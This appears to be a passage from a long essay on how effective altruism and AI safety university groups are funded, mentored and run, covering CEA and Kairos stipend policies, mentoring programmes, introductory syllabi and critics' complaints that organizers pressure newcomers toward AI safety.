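New organizers have an hour-long call with a mentor in each of the first three weeks, and meet less often after that. Mentors typically need at least a year's experience of running a university group. Mentors who have recently done the job can give useful advice about rooms and publicity, but they may also pass on habits of argument they learned as newcomers, as Hawking had feared.

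According to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, applicants must lead a group or plan to start one, be strongly interested in AI safety, and know enough to explain the main concerns about AI risk to a beginner. Kairos does not list the ability to explain the objections, which CEA had told Banerjee's readers it tested in interviews. Organizers who have already been through such a programme can apply for funding without a mentor.

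### Terms in 2026

Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* asks each organizer to spend about an hour on written questions and two short recorded answers. Kairos makes most decisions without a call.

In July 2026, all organizers applying to the Pathfinder Fellowship could request money for their group's activities, but only graduate students could request a stipend (Ogar, 2026, *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students*). On its spring application for support grants, Kairos asked how many graduate organizers would spend at least 15 hours a week on the group, not counting their own research. This suggests Kairos meant to pay people for whom organizing was a substantial job.

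CEA's terms still exclude pay for organizers' time. In its notice about the 2025 pause, CEA mentioned stipends from its mentoring programme "if applicable", so a few organizers may have continued to receive them until then. But under their 2026 terms, neither CEA nor Kairos offers undergraduates pay for running a group.

Kairos has instead begun to pay for more professional help. With its $50 million from Coefficient Giving, Kairos plans to fund regional organizers who each look after several groups. It has also advertised for a generalist to work with group organizers, at a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, or more in expensive cities.

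One project it funds, the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, looks for students who could start groups at American universities that don't have one. Its founders acknowledge that the work takes a lot of time and that the best candidates are often busy. They offer advice and propose to do some of the organizing themselves or send volunteers from other groups, but they do not mention paying the student. This help could make a group easier to start, but it would not replace the wages of a student who needs a job.

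### Did the criticism cause these changes?

The only critic Rose cited on stipends was Rosenfeld, who by then worked with him at Open Philanthropy. Rose did not mention Hawking, Banerjee or the Washington Post. Rosenfeld had complained about generous spending, so public criticism of the movement's money played some part in the decision, or at least in how Rose explained it.

Banerjee's post came out 16 months before the announcement. Open Philanthropy kept offering undergraduate stipends through the next academic year and into the one after. If the post had been decisive, the funder could have changed its terms by autumn 2024. The post could still have had a slower influence, because Rose said his team had been thinking about stipends for some time, and surveys take time to run. CEA suspended its guaranteed stipends only a few months after the post. But McCurdy had already told Banerjee's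 readers that CEA no longer paid organizers by default and might stop paying them, so CEA had started to move in that direction before the post was published or very soon afterwards.

Open Philanthropy gave a shortage of staff as a main reason for passing groups to both CEA and Kairos. The shortage explains the end of undergraduate stipends much less well, because Open Philanthropy kept reviewing AI safety groups' budgets and paying graduate students, and Kairos did not restore undergraduate stipends when it took over with more time for each group.

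The collapse of FTX may have mattered too, since it lost the movement money, damaged its reputation, and could have made students more suspicious of paid organizers. Rose noted that the movement now spent less freely than when Rosenfeld wrote, but he did not mention FTX. A lack of money is unlikely to explain why undergraduate stipends remained absent, because Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and the stipends did not return in 2026 even when Kairos received $50 million. The effect on reputation is harder to judge, because Rose did not say when the surveys took place or whether organizers became more embarrassed about their pay after the collapse.

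Open Philanthropy most likely ended undergraduate stipends for the reason Rose gave, that paying students looked bad on campus. Banerjee had made the same complaint, but Open Philanthropy could have heard it from its own organizers without reading his post. He also complained that groups steered newcomers towards AI risk, which had no visible effect on funding. Under the new terms, graduate students can apply for pay to run an AI safety group but not an EA group, which gives those who need money a reason to choose AI safety.

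## Changes in teaching, retreats and group structure, and the complaints that continued

CEA could change the terms of its grants, but it had less control over how student organizers answered newcomers' objections. It relied on advice, mentoring and a standard syllabus to influence those conversations. It published much of this material, but there is far less evidence of how organizers used it.

### Zack, Otis and Enid

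McCurdy had addressed the complaints about persuasion in a talk at an effective altruism conference in early 2023, some months before Banerjee's post. Covarrubias used the AI model Claude to turn the talk into prose, and the written version came out in 2024. McCurdy drew on anecdotes from almost seven years around university groups, though she wished she had more rigorous data. She described three ways to run a group badly and invented a character for each.

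A newcomer called Skeptical Serena asks Zealous Zack, the salesman, whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action, and whether randomized trials are much use if nobody can. Zack tells her that even 20-year studies show the programmes work. She objects that no study can measure every effect, but he is already talking to someone else, because he wants to reach as many people as possible. Serena leaves, and the group fills up with people like Agreeable Allen and Easily Persuadable Ellie. If Serena hears better arguments later, she may dismiss them because of the bad ones she heard first.

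This is nearly the same story as Hawking's Alice and Bob. It shows that a senior person at CEA took his explanation seriously, but it adds no evidence that groups lost people this way, because Serena, like Alice, is fictional.

Overly Open Otis makes the opposite mistake. When a member wants the group to work on a problem that has affected them personally, Otis agrees because effective altruists disagree about lots of things. McCurdy thought this used up the organizers' limited time and confused outsiders, who had heard that the movement compared causes impartially. Exclusionary Enid, whom McCurdy considered less common, tells a member who would like to work on conflict between great powers that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone and so isn't that important. He thinks a war might make other existential risks more likely, but doesn't say so. Enid decides that he reasons badly because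 he disagrees with people she thinks are smart.

An organizer who tries hard not to be like Otis could easily become like Enid. Telling a member that a cause isn't worth the group's time is close to what Banerjee complained about, even if the organizer is right. It would be better to spend an evening comparing the member's cause with two or three others, since the members would practise cause prioritization and the organizer might learn something.

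McCurdy's ideal group has a core of organizers who each know at least one major cause well and hold their views loosely. Even people who decide against joining come away from its early events thinking the organizers were humble and reasonable, and nobody presses members towards a particular view or career. She advised very new organizers to learn more first or start small, and to ask mentors which of the mistakes they were making. She warned that they probably wouldn't notice the mistakes themselves, because people who are put off tend to leave without answering a survey.

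By the time the talk was published, she thought she had worried too much. She had been less openly enthusiastic about student groups for about a year and called that a mistake.

### Mentors and ten selective universities

CEA passed on such advice mainly through its Organizer Support Programme, in which an experienced mentor helps organizers plan the term over three weeks and often keeps meeting with them for the rest of the semester. The CEA Groups Team rewrote the materials for autumn 2024, when it accepted 97 of 128 applicants and had 23 mentors, or about four organizers per mentor. One mentor reported that some colleagues had at some point mentored up to 15 organizers, which took nearly half their working hours. The same mentor thought CEA did fairly little to make mentors' advice consistent.

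CEA also gave ten groups more help than the rest. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris Pijpers and colleagues on the CEA Groups Team, 2024) lists them as Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Their mentoring began in July instead of late August, and the programme also included a planning retreat in Boston and a workshop on what to do with students who had finished the introductory course. The programme had 15 organizers at the end of October. At the retreat, organizers' average rating of their own motivation to build their group rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10.

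The programme had numerical goals. By the 2026–27 academic year, each group was to produce at least eight new highly engaged people a year who were taking significant action, have 50 or more students complete the introductory course, and send 15 to 20 members to conferences. Hawking had warned about this kind of target. Pijpers and colleagues anticipated the objection, writing that they did not want organizers to "naively optimize" for the numbers. They also wanted at least two groups to become models of community building and good reasoning.

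They reported that overexcited organizers were no longer a common problem, and that CEA was "pretty far from that world right now". CEA was well placed to notice a change in the people it mentored, but less likely to hear from the newcomers those people met, for the reason McCurdy gave in her talk.

Li and colleagues counted 84 highly engaged members at the pilot groups in 2025, up from 36 the year before, and 638 people at the groups' introductory events, up from 205. If there were still ten groups, they averaged 8.4 highly engaged members each. This average is not quite comparable to the target, which counted only new people taking significant action. CEA published no comparable figure for how well members reasoned, so readers cannot track that second goal from year to year.

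### Retreats

In late 2024, CEA cancelled its May-to-September internship and its usual winter retreat for university organizers, an event much like the one that had unsettled Banerjee. CEA did not cite his experience as a reason. It considered both programmes relatively valuable, but the team had fewer than three full-time staff, and CEA thought spending their time on mentoring, grants and the pilot universities would do more to help organizers run good groups. It was also considering moving the retreat to the summer, when organizers could use it to prepare for the new academic year.

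CEA cancelled one retreat but did not reject retreats in general. It had just held its Boston retreat, and student groups could still apply for money to run their own. McCurdy had told Banerjee's readers that CEA could do more to make retreats humble and welcoming, but none of the later announcements described a change in how retreats handled disagreement, such as a session in which someone argued the other side.

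### The introductory course, then and now

When Banerjee wrote, participants already had a formal exercise for raising doubts. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Exercise for 'What do you think?'* (2022) prompted readers to review what they had learned, note their concerns and uncertainties, and return to whatever confused them. In one discussion course's reproduction of *The EA Handbook*, "What Do You Think?" is the seventh of eight chapters, right after the one on AI.

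The parts that can be compared have changed little. In March 2026, the readings in *1. The effectiveness mindset* closely matched those for the first session in an older Centre for Effective Altruism syllabus that a Hungarian group used. AI is still the sixth chapter, but its title has changed from "Smarter Than Us" to *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)*. The chapter's introduction was the same in December 2024 and June 2026, and begins with the claim that transformative AI "may well be developed this century". The chapter has gained newer reading on AI risk, and it also covers s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale).

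In the second session of the Hungarian group's syllabus, participants read that some charities do far more good than others. An essay arguing that charities usually don't differ that much appeared only in a long list of optional material, along with three other critical readings. A busy student would therefore have read the claim but not the objection. Making one critical essay required would fix this and add about half an hour of reading.

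The same syllabus gives a more careful meaning to "taking ideas seriously", the phrase Banerjee disliked. Participants were to ask how they could tell whether an idea was true, what evidence would convince them they were wrong about it, and what the idea implied for their careers. A student who worked through the questions in that order would be doing roughly what Scott Alexander recommended.

Some complaints were about problems that changing the reading list would have done little to fix. An organizer who had attended a retreat for British group leaders described a hypothetical student with doubts about AI safety, whose group leader answers each one with a link to an article or podcast. Eventually the student raises a point that the leader has no link for. The leader awkwardly accepts it and moves on, and the student stops coming. The organizer also wrote of knowing many people who weren't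 convinced by AI safety but felt obliged to work on it.

### Two proposals for better discussion

*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post drafted in December 2022 and published in August 2023, raised concerns like Banerjee's about groups devoted to AI. It pointed out that many of the people running these groups were not experts in AI, and gave examples of how they might mislead students. An organizer might cite the share of researchers who see a given chance of catastrophe without adding that experts disagree widely. Or the organizer might present instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI will seek power and resources because they are useful for almost any goal, as certain. Participants could skim the readings, notice that they were confused, and still accept the conclusion.

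Suggested remedies included reading together during the meeting, opening the discussion by having someone summarize the argument, and checking whether participants could argue well both for and against it. Facilitators were to invite disagreement but also challenge bad ideas, including the dissenters' own, and to stay in touch with the wider field of machine learning, where many people were unconvinced. Most importantly, they were to stop holding conversations in order to persuade people, and instead put that effort into helping motivated students apply for opportunities.

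The author also considered the case against spending time on this. People may do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI is dangerous, and some who examine every argument may end up confused and do nothing. Since alignment researchers disagree about so much, it can be hard to tell bad reasoning from a different starting assumption. These are fair points about working researchers, but they are weaker for first-year students who are still deciding whether to become researchers.

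At least one group worked partly in this way. The Brown AI Safety Team's *BAIST Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) describes eight weekly meetings, each with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion, and no work expected between them. The Hungarian EA group split its two-hour sessions the same way. Neither credited the post, and the match may be a coincidence, since reading during the meeting also suits students with too much homework. This format makes skimming harder, but the discussion still depends on the facilitator.

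*University groups as impact-driven truth-seeking teams*, from March 2024, proposed a bigger change to EA groups. Its author thought organizers were selling students the movement's favourite causes, and that the handbook read more like a manifesto than a research agenda. The author wanted members to work as a small research team and treat the question of how to do the most good as still open. They would debate which problem is most pressing, keep shared documents of arguments for and against each cause, and estimate in spreadsheets how many years of healthy life different choices might save. If a promising student ended up with a cause the movement ignored, the author would count that as a success.

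The author called this a rough, untested idea and acknowledged that busy students might not want the extra work. A commenter replied that three of the handbook's eight weeks already taught general principles, one of which included a reading on forming an independent impression. The commenter also warned that abstract comparisons of causes bore many students, who may then treat effective altruism as an intellectual hobby. But the commenter had heard of early groups that worked much like the proposed teams, and suggested a "cause exploration hackathon", in which members would propose new causes and quickly research them. A workshop template and a course on global priorities research already existed, but the commenter thought nobody had yet produced a really convincing example.

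This would be a much stronger remedy than assigning another reading about independent thought. Students who have to put a number in a spreadsheet soon discover which assumptions their answer depends on, and they can change those assumptions without contradicting the organizer. It would also be easy to test with one discussion group at a time.

### Groups that start with AI

While EA groups argued about how open they left the question of how to do the most good, more students joined groups that had already chosen a cause. Some EA groups helped create these groups. The forum's index of posts on *University groups* includes a June 2023 account from the University of Wisconsin–Madison about incubating groups for particular causes. CEA extended its mentoring to AI safety groups because organizers asked for it, and the first round after Kairos took over the mentoring accepted 35 people from 31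 groups.

CEA wanted to concentrate on groups with no fixed cause. Its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety" and that the movement's value lay in asking how best to help others. This was a partial move towards the separation MacAskill had proposed, but AI stayed in the EA course.

The new groups are open about their subject. Brown's team told applicants that its course was a first step towards a career in technical AI safety research. AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, says its fellowship is for students interested in AI alignment and governance, and that one goal is to give them the vocabulary to discuss AI risks. No one who joined either course could reasonably claim to have been promised an open comparison of causes. The separation therefore answers this part of Banerjee's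 complaint, at least for students who go straight to an AI group.

Separating AI safety groups from EA groups does less to improve the quality of argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of students who join an EA course doubt that AI is a serious danger, but only 10 percent of those who join an AI safety course do. A discussion group of six would include at least one doubter 88 percent of the time on the EA course and 47 percent of the time on the AI safety course. In about half of the AI safety discussions, nobody would raise an objection unless the facilitator did. The EA groups may also lose their best-informed advocates for AI safety, so each side would hear weaker arguments from the other.

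A course within an EA group can have the same problem. An undated AI reading group at Columbia University Effective Altruism began with why artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would be important and when to expect it. Students could then leave after two weeks with no hard feelings. The organizers called this a "graceful exit" and hoped it would leave a good group for discussion. The option is considerate and probably improves attendance, but students who find the first two weeks unconvincing have the most reason to take it, so they may miss the remaining six weeks. An organizer could keep the exit, ask each person who leaves for their main objection, and share those objections with the students who stay.

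### The argument over growth

CEA made growth a central aim of its strategy for 2025 and 2026. McCurdy, by then in charge of that work, expected some organizers to take the announcement as a reason to recruit harder, and asked them not to. She wrote in a comment on the strategy that her talk on common mistakes "still stands" and that groups could defeat their own purpose by trying to grow too much. She advised them to advertise widely at the start of term and then focus on the smaller number of people who took the ideas most seriously. She had given nearly the same advice in 2022, and it was still weak in one respect, because a thoughtful critic may not look serious in the first few weeks.

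CEA adopted four principles for its growth work. The first was that real impact mattered more than numerical targets. As an example of restraint, Li and colleagues wrote that CEA chose not to market its board of job and project opportunities because it did not think the board was ready for more users. They also said that growing too fast risked changing the movement's culture and reasoning. *Growing requires growth* describes how CEA nonetheless moved from separate goals for each team to a growth ambition for the whole organization, and built new systems to track it.

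*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) objected to CEA's whole direction. It was posted by the user hbesceli, who had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and managed grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund until March 2026. hbesceli argued that effective altruism was becoming an ideology because its community builders guided people along a funnel towards answers the builders had already chosen. In hbesceli's view, pursuing growth made this worse, because people who already share the movement's outlook are easier to interest than people who accept its principles but doubt its conclusions. hbesceli argued that the doubters seem less committed, get fewer opportunities and drift away.

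The most useful evidence came from hbesceli, who ran CEA's Community Building Grants programme from 2018 to 2021 and decided on further funding largely by looking at cases where a group member had landed a potentially high-impact role. Organizers were therefore giving careers advice while their own funding depended on what the person chose. hbesceli compared this to a university guidance counsellor whose job depends on people going into specific careers, and would be very wary of students asking such a counsellor for advice. Because hbesceli set the incentive, this account is more credible than a student's guess about what funders wanted. But hbesceli found it hard to say what effect the incentive had, and did not know whether funders still worked this way.

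Other parts of the case are weaker. A 2022 Twitter poll in which 70 percent called effective altruism an ideology came before the growth strategy and offers little evidence about student groups. hbesceli also knew of no long-standing members who belonged to a local group, but people leave student societies of every kind once they have careers and families.

Tristan Katz replied that effective altruism had always meant answering the question and acting on the answer. Katz compared organizers to science teachers, who tell pupils how cells work while still encouraging them to question things, and saw nothing wrong with organizers doing the same for AI safety. Organizers in Switzerland, where Katz lives, still asked newcomers to compare causes for themselves. When another reader asked whether effective altruists should be as confident as a biologist is about cells, Katz settled on economics as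 a closer comparison. A third reader objected that economists vigorously dispute the arguments about AI. The teaching analogy works for the parts of the course with strong evidence, such as the value of mosquito nets, and gets steadily weaker as the course moves towards AI.

Someone else suggested that the open question had faded because people now expected powerful AI sooner and felt they had less time to debate, which the commenter found sad but reasonable. If so, the pressure on newcomers to agree may grow with the sense of urgency, whatever CEA's growth targets are. MacAskill had feared something close to this in 2023. Another reader cited the 2024 community survey, in which overall satisfaction had held steady, though people who had joined earlier were less satisfied. The survey came too early to show any effect of the new strategy.

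McCurdy, replying for CEA, agreed that the questioning side of effective altruism mattered, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". She accepted that every metric has drawbacks and can distort behaviour, but said CEA needed some way to know whether people were taking useful action. She asked readers to send any evidence that CEA's work was harming the community's health. This was a fair request to make of hbesceli, who had relied heavily on impressions, but McCurdy had explained in her own talk why the people with the best evidence would be unlikely to send it.

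hbesceli's essay leaves out several of the old complaints. Scripted introductions, secret contact records, free books and student pay do not come up, although they had taken up much of the discussion in 2022 and 2023. Hawking's objection to counting converts has lasted better, and so has his suspicion that groups keep the people who agree most readily. hbesceli thought that anyone who mainly wanted more people in AI safety should recruit for it openly, as a commenter on Banerjee's post had also said and as the separate AI safety groups now do.

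One commenter in the discussion raised a newer version of Mukobi's worry about training people who would make AI more powerful. The commenter thought the movement might end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic, and took this as another reason not to judge student groups by the jobs their members get. A second commenter replied that only a tiny share of the jobs 80,000 Hours recommended were at Anthropic. Counting careers would not settle the matter, because a group would get the same credit for a member who made AI safer as for one who made it more dangerous in a similar job.
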